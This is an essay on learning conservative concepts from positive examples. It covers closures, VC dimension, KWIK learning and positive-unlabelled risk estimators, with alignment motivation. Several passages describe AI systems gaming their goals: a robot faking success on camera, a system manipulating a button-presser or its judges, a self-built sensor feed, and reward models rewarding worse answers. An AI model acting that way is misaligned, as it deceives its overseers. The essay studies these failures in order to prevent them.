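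In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor considered searching for a simple set of good burritos from which the training burritos could be a uniform random sample, but rejected the idea because she thought this assumption about sampling was too strong. Cooks make some kinds of burrito far more often than others. A learner that has seen a thousand burritos without squid will take this as evidence that squid doesn't belong, when it may only be unpopular. The learner's mistakes will therefore mostly be rejections of good burritos.

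Her other objection is more worrying, because it concerns false acceptances. The size principle penalises a concept for including a region according to how many arrangements the region contains, and orderly, low-entropy regions contain very few. Suppose ordinary burritos account for a trillion arrangements and some frozen crystals account for a thousand. Including the crystals enlarges the concept by one part in a billion. Even after 10,000 examples, this lowers the concept's probability by only about 0.001%, so the learner barely favours leaving them out. If they are left in, an optimiser that scores crystals highly for some other reason would be free to make them.

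Taylor's variant replaces the uniform distribution with the universal prior, the weighting by simplicity used in Solomonoff induction. Simple arrangements then carry more weight, so the concept is penalized more for including them, which addresses the problem with the crystals. But the examples would still have to be random draws of a very particular kind, and she thought the method was unlikely to give reasonable results.

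### Charging a classifier for the space it claims

The alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed penalising breadth directly, without any assumption about where the examples came from. An ordinary cat-and-dog classifier labels every possible image as a cat or a dog, whereas Turner's would answer "unknown" for almost all of them. It would be trained to minimise the sum of three penalties: one for errors on the labelled cases, one for complexity, and one that rises with V, the share of the input space it assigns to any known class.

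In the size principle, the number of examples determines how much a concept's size counts. Turner doesn't specify the weight of the size penalty, so the designer has to choose it. If the penalty is too heavy, the classifier will exclude some of its own training examples to keep the concept small. Adding enough examples like the excluded ones would expand the boundary to include them.

V is easy to measure for a decision tree, a classifier that tests one variable at a time. If the input is one pixel with 256 levels of brightness and the tree labels the top 192 "dog", V is 75%. A neural network that classifies photographs has too many possible inputs to check them all. Random sampling helps little, because random pixels almost never look like a dog.

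Turner's most promising idea was to compress the images first with an autoencoder, a network that reduces each image to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the original. One could then measure how much of the compressed space the classifier labels positive. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of a shape's volume lies near its surface (for a ball in 100 dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius holds 99.997%), so finding the outer boundary would be enough. The computation required would still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Turner suggested testing the idea first on input spaces small enough to count every input.

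Compression also introduces a risk. Taylor and colleagues (2016) considered a related plan, in which a system reduces its examples to their important features and generates new cases that match them on those features alone. They warned that an autoencoder may have edge cases too, meaning weird objects whose compressed description matches that of an ordinary screwdriver. A classifier that accepts only a tiny part of the compressed space could still accept all of these objects.

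### Burritos and pictures of burritos

The size principle and the volume penalty both involve counting cases, so their results depend on what a case is. If the cases are photographs, narrowing the boundary can't exclude a poisoned burrito that looks just like a safe one, because its picture can lie at the centre of the concept. Yudkowsky therefore wants the system to draw the boundary around its model of what caused its sensory data.

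Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* shows how hard it can be to identify the right cause. One person holds up strawberries and other objects in front of a camera, and another presses a button for each strawberry. The concepts "strawberry" and "whatever makes that person press the button" fit the training data equally well, but a system that learned the second might manipulate the person into pressing the button. The page suggests requiring the learned concept to relate the object directly to the button signal, without a path through the person who presses it.

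A comment on the same page describes a real case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team demonstrated a task to a robot (putting a block into a slot, as the commenter remembers it), trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to achieve what it recognised. The robot held the block so that it appeared on camera to be in the slot when it was far away. Adding information about the robot's joint positions apparently fixed the problem.

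Adding more sensors will not always be enough. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to put a sandwich in a room but could produce the right camera and scale readings with a printed picture and a rock of the right weight. They suggest starting from a situation where the room certainly contains a real sandwich. The system then scores other situations by how closely they resemble this one on a small number of features, chosen because they help predict what the system will observe next. Such features should expose the picture, since moving the camera would reveal the paper.

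A virtual-reality feed that the system had built for its own sensors could go undetected, because it could respond to every action exactly as a real room would. The researchers tentatively suggest using only features that change slowly. No sandwich is present just before the system plugs in the feed, and slow features can't jump immediately to the values they take when one is. The researchers had not worked this out formally.

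### Does conservatism need a method of its own?

A heavy penalty on false acceptances does not remove the need for a separate method, although some readers of Yudkowsky's page think it does. In the number game, all four concepts classify all seven numbers correctly, so none of them incurs the penalty, however heavy it is. The choice then depends only on the preference for simplicity, which favors "all odd numbers".

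The penalty would produce a conservative concept if the training set also contained cases drawn at random from the whole space and labelled bad. The false acceptance rate would then roughly equal the share of the space that the concept covers, which is Turner's V.

Christiano (2016) suggested that a system should make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. A learner that is unsure what "burrito" means, and gives some probability to several definitions, would then choose something that fits nearly all of them, so its uncertainty would make it cautious without a special rule.

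Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that a system trying to be as sure as possible that something fits a concept would stay close to its positive examples. He imagined a system whose positive examples are fresh burritos and whose negative ones are stale. It might remove every trace of staleness and continue past anything people would recognise as fresh. Considering the possibility that a burrito can be too fresh might restrain it, but he saw no guarantee that it would consider this. It might also learn to model the people who judge burritos and present them with a bizarre object that makes them feel certain it is a burrito. He conceded that a learner might turn out to be conservative if it considered a wide enough range of meanings for the concept. For systems not far beyond human ability, he thought that building in conservatism directly might be easier.

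The objection is stronger if a judge's verdict defines the concept, as Christiano preferred, because a system that can recognise things that are definitely burritos then gets its reward by making them.

This works only if the system is penalized for doubtful burritos, and a judge that can be fooled may reward them instead. Something similar happened in experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the smaller reward models gave rising scores to answers that were getting worse. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can build a good enough judge.

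In the discussion under Arbital's list of open problems, a defender of learning says it is an empirical question which parts of the problem will be hard to learn. The reply is that the evidence may come too late. A small system might seem to learn the concept perfectly only because its test cases resemble its training cases, and the flaw would show up when a powerful system was already in use.

Taylor and colleagues question whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, and their doubt applies even if everyone agrees that conservatism is worth having. In the number game, different methods draw different boundaries. Always choosing the smallest concept gives only the listed numbers, while the size principle with the priors in the table favours the primes. The closure, which contains only what every fitting concept accepts, also gives only the listed numbers, but it becomes the primes if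 the list isn't among the candidates. A designer who asks for "the conservative concept" still has to specify how narrow it should be, because the four examples don't determine that.

### Extending the concept instead

Armstrong would rather have systems learn to extend a concept to new situations than keep them out of those situations. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a system trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the word always agree, so nothing in training shows which one matters. When the system meets a smiling face marked "sad", it should detect that the two now disagree and generate several possible interpretations of its reward.

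The candidate features the system needs depend on the new cases. Armstrong gives the example of images in which one handwritten digit sits above another, and the two always match in training. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any curve of either digit would also be enough to classify the images. If the system later sees many unlabelled images of a zero above a one, or the reverse, it can tell that it should separate the upper digit from the lower one.

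His best argument for extension comes from history. The sentence "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women. A conservative concept fitted to the people who could vote when the sentence was written would have left women out, and more examples from the same period wouldn't have corrected it. False rejections are a minor nuisance in a machine that makes lunch, but they can be serious injustices when a concept is meant to guide a society for a long time.

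Extension can keep some of the caution. Armstrong suggests combining the candidates so that high scores on some can't easily make up for a very low score on another, for example by adding the logarithms of the scores. Suppose one option scores 10 on the first reading of "happy" and 0.1 on the second, while another option scores 4 on both. The first option ranks higher if the scores themselves are added, by 10.1 to 8, but the second ranks higher if their natural logarithms are added, by about 2.8 to 0.

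Armstrong calls this a placeholder rather than a full method. It fails when the candidates are direct opposites, as his interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out. Filan's example was a person who wants a high bank balance until some unrelated record reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless there was some sign of it in the person's behaviour.

He also says that no theory shows that safe extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. A system that extends a concept can therefore be wrong where a conservative one would have refused to act. Yudkowsky's proposal allows an option between extending the concept and refusing, because a conservative system could flag an unusual burrito, or an unusual step in making it, and ask a person before going ahead. People could then widen the concept themselves, if they can judge the case they are shown.

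## What positive examples can prove about a new case

A system that asks people about unusual burritos needs a way to tell which burritos it can make without asking. Learning theory offers a method with a proof. The learner starts with a set of candidate concepts, called the hypothesis class, and rules out every candidate that excludes any of the positive examples. It then accepts a new case only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The cases that pass this test form the closure of the examples.

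Suppose the learner sees only the Soviet tanks from the army parable's photographs, all in sunshine, and has two candidate rules, "Soviet tank" and "sunny day". The closure then contains only Soviet tanks on sunny days, so the learner doesn't need to find out which rule people had in mind. It correctly rejects an American tank in sunshine, but it also rejects a Soviet tank under cloud, which is a false rejection.

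The closure makes no false acceptances, and the proof, which Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) give in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, takes two lines:

1. Assume that the true concept is one of the candidates. It contains all the positive examples, so the learner never crosses it out.
2. A case in the closure belongs to every remaining candidate, and therefore to the true concept.

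The assumption in the first line is called realisability. If it holds, the proof needs very little else. It works with one example or a million, wherever the new case comes from. Most guarantees in machine learning cover only new cases from the same source as the training data, but this one also covers a case that an optimiser picked out of billions because it was cheap.

The proof does not establish whether the closure contains anything beyond the examples. In the number game, the closure contained only the four listed numbers as long as the list itself was one of the candidates. The candidates the learner starts with determine how far the closure extends beyond the examples.

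### A box around the good burritos

Suppose the learner measures the weight and salt content of each burrito, and every candidate sets a lower and an upper limit on both. On a chart, each candidate is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The closure is the smallest such rectangle that contains all the examples, called their bounding box. If the examples range from 300 to 500 grams in weight and from 2 to 5 grams in salt content, the learner accepts a 410-gram burrito with 3.3 grams of salt, even if no example was quite like it. It rejects a 520-gram burrito.

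The box can only be too small, and a standard argument shows how quickly it grows. Let ε be the share of good burritos we are willing to miss. We draw a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the good burritos. If at least one example lands in each strip, the box reaches into all four, so any good burrito it misses lies in one of them, and the box misses at most a share ε.

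The chance that n examples all miss a particular strip is (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/4). The chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most four times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of an unlucky sample that we are willing to run, gives

n = (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

The learner needs 480 examples to reject no more than 5% of good burritos, with 99% confidence. It will usually reject fewer. A new good burrito is equally likely to have any of the 481 ranks by weight, so the chance that it is the lightest or the heaviest is 2/481. The same is true for salt, so the box rejects at most about 0.8% of good burritos on average.

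Every further measurement adds two sides to the box and two strips to the argument. With d measurements, the formula becomes (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ), which gives these numbers for the same 5% and 99%:

| Measurements | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 212 |
| 2 | 480 |
| 10 | 3,041 |
| 100 | 39,614 |
| 1,000 | about 488,000 |

The number of burritos required grows only a little faster than the number of measurements, so a food company could probably collect as many as the last row requires. But Taylor's files record the position of every atom in a burrito, which takes about 10²⁶ numbers, and the formula would then require more than 10²⁹ burritos.

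If the learner also measures toxin and squid, a box drawn around burritos that contain neither will exclude any burrito that contains either. Five examples are plenty. The size principle required far more because the learner needed evidence to exclude the toxin, whereas here it needs evidence to include anything.

### Boundaries that slope

Rectangles are an unusually favourable case. Suppose instead that a burrito is good if some weighted sum of its salt and chilli is on the correct side of a limit, and that the learner knows neither the weights nor the limit. Each candidate is then a half-plane, which is everything on one side of a straight line.

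The closure is now the convex hull of the examples, the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them. For any point outside the hull, a straight line separates that point from all the examples, so at least one remaining candidate rejects it.

Now suppose that the good cases all lie on a circle. The hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, which are the examples. Every new good case falls outside the hull, so the learner rejects it, however many examples it has seen. A cleverer learner can't solve this by guessing, because the true line might cut off any one of the unseen points on the circle.

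If the good cases filled the whole disc evenly, the polygon would soon cover nearly all of it. But a learner that doesn't know the distribution can't count on this. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) sum up the classical theory by saying that "almost no interesting classes" are learnable from positive examples alone, and give half-planes as their example. They get round this by also giving the learner unlabelled cases.

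Optimising over a hull can also fail to produce anything new. If the cost of a burrito is a weighted sum of its measurements, the cheapest point in the hull is always at a corner. The corners are training examples, so the system is perfectly safe but is back to copying them.

### Hulls in many dimensions

With more measurements, the hull misses most new cases even when the good ones are spread out evenly. Suppose they fill a ball in d dimensions. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, prove that for large d the hull of n random points covers a share e^(−x) of the ball when n is about

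(d/2x)^(d/2).

The learner needs roughly 400 billion examples in 20 dimensions, and nearly 10⁹³ in 100, to cover half the ball and so accept half of the new good cases. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit. The number needed also depends on the shape. For a cube, as *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) explains, a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension d is enough, but for a ball the number must grow faster than any exponential.

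Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988 that if someone draws fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d random points from a d-dimensional ball, almost certainly none of them lies inside the hull of the others when d is large. In 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, quote it as if it were the number of points needed to enclose one new point. Enclosing a new point takes far more points, so the correction strengthens their argument.

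In their experiments, they used a network already trained on a large photo collection to turn each real image into a list of 512 numbers, or features. They then picked a few features at random and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
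| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These hulls enclosed training images of every class at once. A positive-only learner would have images of a single class, so its hull could only be smaller.

Even if real burritos vary in only a few ways, we may still need a very large number of examples when we take many measurements. Balestriero and colleagues also generated artificial data in which one number determined each point, so that the points formed a curve winding through many dimensions. The number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through. The circle is a simple case of the same problem, because it is a one-dimensional curve, yet no finite number of examples encloses the rest of it.

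*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) reports a dissenting result. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, which holds the features computed just before the network gives its answer, most test samples did lie inside the hull of the training set. A hull suits this layer because networks usually separate their classes there with flat boundaries. But the guarantee then covers only what the features record, which is the weakness Taylor and colleagues saw in autoencoders.

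### Which concepts can be learned this way

The difference between rectangles and half-planes follows from a general theorem, which needs a precise definition of success. The learner receives n random good cases. We then test its rule on cases from a distribution that contains both good and bad ones, and the rule should be wrong on at most a share ε of them, with probability at least 1 − δ. The required n may depend on ε and δ, but not on the distribution or on which candidate is true. (Gold's learner of 1967 had an easier task, because it only had to settle on the right answer eventually.)

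The theorem also uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a hypothesis class is, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into two groups, some candidate in the class contains all of the first group and none of the second. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Half-planes shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Axis-aligned rectangles shatter four points arranged in a diamond. They can't shatter any five points, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the rest. Their VC dimension is therefore 4. Convex polygons shatter any number of points on a circle, because joining up any subset gives a polygon that excludes the other points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

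With both good and bad examples, a learner can master a class exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Any candidate in the class that fits the labels will then be nearly right, given enough examples. Half-planes are easier to learn than rectangles in this setting because their VC dimension is lower.

That rule fails for positive examples, because "everything is a burrito" fits them all. Mihály Gereb-Graus showed in his 1989 doctoral thesis that a class is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when the set of all finite intersections of its candidates has finite VC dimension. Axis-aligned rectangles meet this condition, because the intersection of two overlapping ones is another axis-aligned rectangle. Half-planes do not, because their intersections include all convex polygons, which have infinite VC dimension.

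One direction of the theorem is fairly easy to see. The learner outputs the closure, which is an intersection of candidates. If the class of such intersections has finite VC dimension, then with enough examples, any set in the class that contains all of them will also contain nearly all the good cases. The closure is such a set, and it accepts no bad cases, so its total error is small.

An invented example illustrates the other direction. Suppose that exactly one recipe in a book of 1,000 is poisonous, and that each candidate names a different recipe as the poisonous one. The VC dimension is only 1, since no candidate excludes two recipes. A learner that saw the poisonous recipe labeled as such would know the right candidate immediately, but one that has seen only 50 good recipes can't tell which of the other 950 is poisonous. Accepting all 950 lets in the poisonous one, which may make up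 half of the test cases, while rejecting them all loses about 95% of the good recipes. The problem gets worse with a longer book, and if the number of recipes is unlimited, no fixed number of examples is enough. In that case, intersections of the candidates can exclude any recipes we choose, which is why the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite.

Failures of this kind are common. *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples* (Shvaytser, 1990) gives a simple test for classes that can't be learned from a polynomial number of positive examples (a number bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size). The test rules out several types of logical formula, the majority function, which returns yes when most of its inputs are yes, and a neural network with a single threshold unit, which is about the simplest neural network.

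### When the answer has to be a candidate

Gereb-Graus's learner may output a set that isn't one of its candidates. If the candidates are half-planes, for example, it would output a polygon. A designer might not want this, perhaps because the system can store only rules of a certain form. Theorists call a learner proper if it always outputs one of its candidates.

In 1987, B. K. Natarajan studied proper learners that were allowed no false acceptances. He showed that such learning is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and the closure of any set of examples is also a candidate. He conjectured that proper learners would still need the second condition even if they were allowed a few false acceptances.

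Ben-David and colleagues proved him wrong in June 2026. Their counterexample uses sets of numbers, but it also works with menus. One possible menu has only a bean burrito, another has only a rice burrito, and every other menu has both plus exactly one special from an endless list. Suppose the learner has often seen both bean and rice burritos but never a special. It can infer that the menu has a special, but not which one. The closure is "bean and rice only", which is not a possible menu.

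The learner adds one special to its answer, chosen at random from a long list. If the list has 2,000 specials, any given wrong one has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of being added. The learner therefore wrongly accepts at most 0.05% of test cases in expectation, and the chance that it wrongly accepts more than 5% is at most 1%. So a proper learner can succeed here, even though the closure isn't a candidate.

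The general condition is called uniform exterior separability. For any set of examples that fits some candidate, and any small tolerance, say 1%, there must be a list of candidates that all contain the examples, with no case outside the closure appearing in more than 1% of them. The length of the list may depend on the tolerance but not on the examples. If the learner picks a candidate from the list at random, any particular case outside the closure has at most a 1% chance of being in it. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when it meets this condition and has finite VC dimension.

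Learning can fail even with a much smaller class, one with only two possible menus: plain and chicken, or plain and fish. If the learner has seen only plain burritos and must pick one of these menus, either choice may accept a filling that isn't on the true menu. Choosing by coin toss only reduces the chance of this error to one half. A learner that can answer "plain only" avoids the problem.

A learner that can always avoid a finite list of known poisons may still accept one that isn't on the list. In another of their examples, every candidate contains the numbers 1 and 2 and all the numbers from some starting point upwards. For any finite list of bad numbers, some candidate starts beyond all of them. But however the learner chooses the starting point, it will almost always accept a large enough number, and a bad number may be that large.

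These results are less useful to a producer than to an inspector, because a producer searching through the accepted cases could settle on the one that was wrongly accepted. Randomness protects against bad cases fixed in advance, but an optimiser chooses its case after the learner has answered. A producer therefore needs Natarajan's stricter standard, and the simplest way to meet it is to let the system output the closure even when the closure isn't a candidate.

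His condition also becomes necessary again if the learner has to be stable. A stable learner keeps its answer when it receives further examples that the answer already covers. Ben-David and colleagues show that proper learners can be stable only if the closure is always a candidate.

### When no candidate can express "not poisoned"

All the guarantees against false acceptance in this theory rest on realisability. A burrito that weighs 400 grams and contains 3 grams of salt and a lethal dose of toxin sits in the middle of the bounding box for weight and salt. Every candidate accepts it, because none of them depends on toxin. The first line of the proof is false here because the true concept, "safe burrito", is not among the candidates. More examples won't help, since they can only make the box larger.

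A learner can measure the right thing and still accept bad cases if no candidate matches the true concept. Suppose it records the temperature at which each burrito was kept the previous day, and every candidate is a single range of temperatures. Some of the good burritos were in a refrigerator at 3°C and others in a warming cabinet at 70°C. The closure runs from 3°C to 70°C, so the learner accepts a burrito kept at 35°C, which is ideal for bacteria. The true concept excludes temperatures in the middle, but no single range can do that and still include both 3°C and 70°C.

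Combinations of ingredients cause the same problem. If two additives are harmless separately but toxic together, good burritos may contain either one but never both. A box that includes burritos with either additive also includes burritos with both. An optimiser makes such combinations more likely, because the cheapest point in a box is at a corner, where every ingredient is at an extreme of its range. Probably no training burrito had that combination, so the only reason to think it safe is the assumption that the true concept is a box.

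Positive examples rarely reveal that the true concept is not among the candidates. They can do so only if no candidate contains them all, and when the candidates are boxes, any finite collection of burritos fits inside one. The learner would keep finding boxes that fit every example even if the true concept were not a box.

Adding more candidates, including ones with gaps, forbidden combinations and limits on many more substances, makes it more likely that the true concept is among them. But a case has to satisfy every remaining candidate, so adding candidates can shrink the closure but never enlarge it. If every possible set of burritos is a candidate, realisability is certain, but the closure contains only the training examples. A designer who wants the system to make new things has to rule out some concepts in advance, and the positive examples can't show whether that was justified.

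The proof also assumes that the positive examples are good. If one burrito in the training set contained an undetected trace of toxin, the box would stretch to include that amount, and the learner would accept the same dose in every later burrito.

### Asking about the doubtful cases

A closure learner treats cases that every candidate rejects the same way as cases on which the candidates disagree. Taylor and colleagues discuss a framework that separates the two, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner answers only when all its plausible hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the label.

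If its candidates were "Soviet tank" and "sunny day", this learner would ask about the first Soviet tank it saw under cloud. The answer would eliminate one candidate, so the learner would never have to ask again. The closure learner would keep rejecting tanks under cloud until somebody added one to its examples.

The framework requires a limit on the number of questions. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so a learner with a finite class of k candidates asks at most k − 1 questions. Suppose the only uncertainty is the maximum weight of a burrito, which could be any whole number of grams from 500 to 1,000. There are then 501 candidates, so the learner asks at most 500 questions. It would need all 500 if each new burrito were a gram heavier than the last and people approved every one.

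A learner that could choose its own questions would halve the range with each one and finish in nine questions. Taylor and colleagues describe such active learners, which might create a picture of an American tank in sunshine just to ask about it. For a system that makes food, this could mean making a burrito it is unsure about to find out whether it should have made it.

Taylor and colleagues were interested in KWIK learning because it doesn't assume that new cases resemble the old ones and, under the right conditions, makes no serious mistakes. They also list its limits as of 2016. Efficient methods existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few variables. KWIK learning also needs realisability, meaning that the plausible set includes the right hypothesis from the start. Otherwise, the hypotheses in the set may all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner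 won't ask a person. A variant by István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári (2011) tolerates some violations of this assumption, but the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules. The person also has to answer correctly, which is least likely for a dangerous burrito that looks ordinary.

The 2016 suggestion was that a conservative concept could be the set of "unambiguously positive" cases. If a case is unambiguous only when every candidate that fits the examples contains it, the conservative concept is the closure, with the strengths and weaknesses described above. The word "plausible" also allows a looser reading, in which the learner gives each candidate a probability, as Tenenbaum's does, and accepts a case if the candidates that contain it have a high enough total probability.

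In the number game with the illustrative priors, the numbers 7, 11 and 17 each had a 76% chance of belonging. A learner with a threshold of 75% would accept all three, while one with a threshold of 95% would accept only the four examples. If the priors are right, the risk for any accepted number is at most 24%, even if an optimiser chose it. But the risks are not independent. If the true concept is the bare list of four examples, 7, 11 and 17 are all wrong. Similarly, if a system makes a thousand different things under such a rule, most of them may be bad for the same reason. The priors also bring back the problem of realisability, because a concept that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero and never counts against any case.

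## What unlabelled data add

Suppose again that exactly one recipe in a book of 1,000 is poisonous. A learner that has seen 50 different good recipes can't tell which of the other 950 to avoid. Suppose it then sees 100 unlabelled recipes, picked at random from the meals people are about to cook. If half of these are the same recipe, and it isn't among the good examples, the learner should reject it, because a good recipe that popular would almost certainly have been among the examples.

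The learner found the recipe without anyone labelling it as bad, by comparing a collection of good cases with a mixed collection, usually called the pool. All positive-unlabelled learning depends on some version of this comparison.

### Counting errors without labels

Let π be the share of good cases in the pool. Suppose a classifier accepts a share a of the good examples and a share u of the pool. If the good examples are typical, the good cases it accepts make up πa of the pool. Everything else it accepts must be bad:

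false acceptances = u − πa.

The good cases it rejects make up π(1 − a) of the pool, so its total error is

error = π(1 − a) + u − πa.

Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues published the first estimator of this kind in 2014, and many later methods are based on it.

For example, suppose 30% of the pool is good, and the classifier accepts 90% of the good examples and 35% of the pool overall. It wrongly rejects good examples making up 0.03 of the pool and wrongly accepts bad ones making up 0.35 − 0.27 = 0.08, so its estimated error is 0.11. Since 70% of the pool is bad, we can calculate that the classifier accepts about 11% of the bad examples without having to identify any of them.

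The estimate depends heavily on π, the share of good cases, and overestimating π makes a classifier look safer than it is. If someone sets π to 0.35 by mistake, the estimated error is 0.035 + 0.35 − 0.315 = 0.07, and the estimated false acceptances fall by more than half, from 0.08 to 0.035.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, report a theorem that helps to show how much a pool is worth. Let there be n₊ good examples, n₋ bad ones and nᵤ unlabelled ones. Under mild conditions, learning from good and unlabelled examples has a tighter error guarantee than learning from good and bad ones if

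π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋.

One of their experiments involved separating even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. About half of the digits were even. By this formula, the unlabelled digits are worth about 85 labelled odd digits. An unlimited number of unlabelled digits would be worth only 100, because the learner would still have just 100 labelled even digits to compare them with.

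### When the estimate falls below zero

Suppose a classifier accepts all the labelled good examples but only 25% of the pool. If π is 0.3, the estimated share of false acceptances is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, which is impossible. Of every 100 cases in the pool, 30 are good and the classifier accepts only 25, so it must be rejecting at least a sixth of the good cases there, despite accepting all the labelled ones.

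Memorisation, as well as chance, can produce a small discrepancy like this. A flexible neural network can learn to recognise the individual labelled examples and reject nearly everything else. Training minimises the estimated error, so it favours this behaviour, and the estimate can keep falling as the classifier gets worse.

Kiryo and colleagues replace the false-acceptance term with zero whenever it is negative:

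error = π(1 − a) + max(0, u − πa).

Training usually works through the data in small batches. If the term falls too far below zero on one batch, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to raise it. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow.

They tested the correction on the digits, comparing it with an ordinary learner given 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits. The network they used had about 500 times as many parameters as the ordinary learner had labelled examples. With the uncorrected estimate, the positive-unlabelled network's test error started below the ordinary learner's but ended above it. With the correction, it ended with the lowest error of the three. Researchers still build on this estimator. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), for instance, adapts it to pools with very unequal numbers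 of good and bad cases.

### Finding the share of good cases

The formula needs the labelled examples to be a random sample of all the good cases. If people mostly label popular burritos, which are easy for the classifier to recognise, *a* will be too high. Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of the labelled burritos but only 80% of all the good ones. In the earlier example, the true share of false acceptances is then 0.11, rather than the 0.08 the formula gives.

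It also needs π, and the data may not determine it. Suppose 35% of the pool looks exactly like good burritos, but a seventh of these contain a toxin that the learner doesn't measure, so the true π is 0.3. A pool in which all 35% were good would look the same, and no amount of data would distinguish the two.

Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that no portion of the bad cases has the same distribution as the good ones. The toxin breaks this assumption. A learner that relies on it would estimate 0.35 and classify the poisoned burritos as good.

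Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples - Finite size sample bounds*, work out the cost of not knowing π when none of the candidate concepts is perfect. Without further assumptions, the best a learner can promise is an error close to

max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

times that of the best candidate. If π is 0.3 and the best candidate is wrong about 3% of cases, the learner can promise an error of about 7%. If only 1% of the pool is good, the factor is 99, and the promise is worthless unless the best candidate is almost perfect.

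Under realisability, the learner doesn't need π. Bing Liu and colleagues showed in 2002 that, among the candidates that accept every good example, it can choose the one that accepts the fewest cases from the pool. In the recipe book, every candidate rejects exactly one recipe, so this rule rejects, of the recipes never seen as good, the one most common in the pool.

Their rule makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable, including half-planes, which no method can learn from positive examples alone. For a class of VC dimension d and an error of at most ε, the number of positive examples needed is roughly proportional to d/ε, and the learner needs about as many unlabelled ones. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no method can manage with far fewer positive examples.

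Their lower bound on the number of unlabelled examples depends on what they call the claw number. This is the largest h for which there are arbitrarily large sets of cases where, for any h cases in the set, some candidate leaves out exactly those h and keeps the rest. In a recipe book of unlimited length, h is 1. If h is at least 1, the pool needs at least on the order of h/ε cases. If h is 0, positive examples are enough by themselves, so h = 0 is another way to state Gereb-Graus's condition.

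They also allow for some bias in the labelling. If some kinds of good burrito are ten times rarer among the labelled examples than among good burritos in general, the learner needs about ten times as many labelled examples. It can still succeed without knowing π, as long as one of the candidates is right.

### A pool from somewhere else

In practice, unlike in the cases discussed so far, the unlabelled pool often comes from a different source than the cases the classifier will be used on. A hospital might have confirmed cases of a disease from its own specialised programme and unlabelled records from the whole country. Lee and colleagues ask how far such a pool can differ from the cases the classifier will be used on.

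Let D* be the distribution of cases in use and D the distribution of the pool. Their condition is that every set of cases S satisfies

D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q),

where σ is at most 1 and q is at least 1. If half the pool comes from D* and the other half is irrelevant, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. The pool can contain any amount of extra material at the price of a smaller σ, but it can't leave out anything that matters. A set that has probability zero in the pool must have probability zero in use.

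Under this condition, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable from good examples and the imperfect pool. The number of examples required is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by (εσ)^(2q). Ignoring constants and logarithms, with σ = 1/2 and an error of 5%, this is 1,600 examples per unit of VC dimension if q = 1 and about 2.6 million if q = 2.

Unlabelled data can mislead simpler methods when they include objects the classifier will never be used on. Suppose a kitchen's good burritos weigh 300 to 500 grams and its bad ones weigh less than 300. Each candidate rule sets a single limit, either a minimum or a maximum weight, and the true rule is "at least 300 grams". The unlabelled pool holds 1,000 objects: 300 good burritos, 300 underweight ones and 400 two-kilogram parcels of a kind that won't appear in use.

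A common shortcut is to treat everything in the pool as bad and pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. Suppose there are also 1,000 labelled good burritos. The true rule accepts all of them, but from the pool it also accepts 300 good burritos and 400 parcels, which count as 700 mistakes. The rule "at most 500 grams" makes only 600 mistakes, so it wins, even though it accepts every underweight burrito. Collecting more data in the same proportions won't change this.

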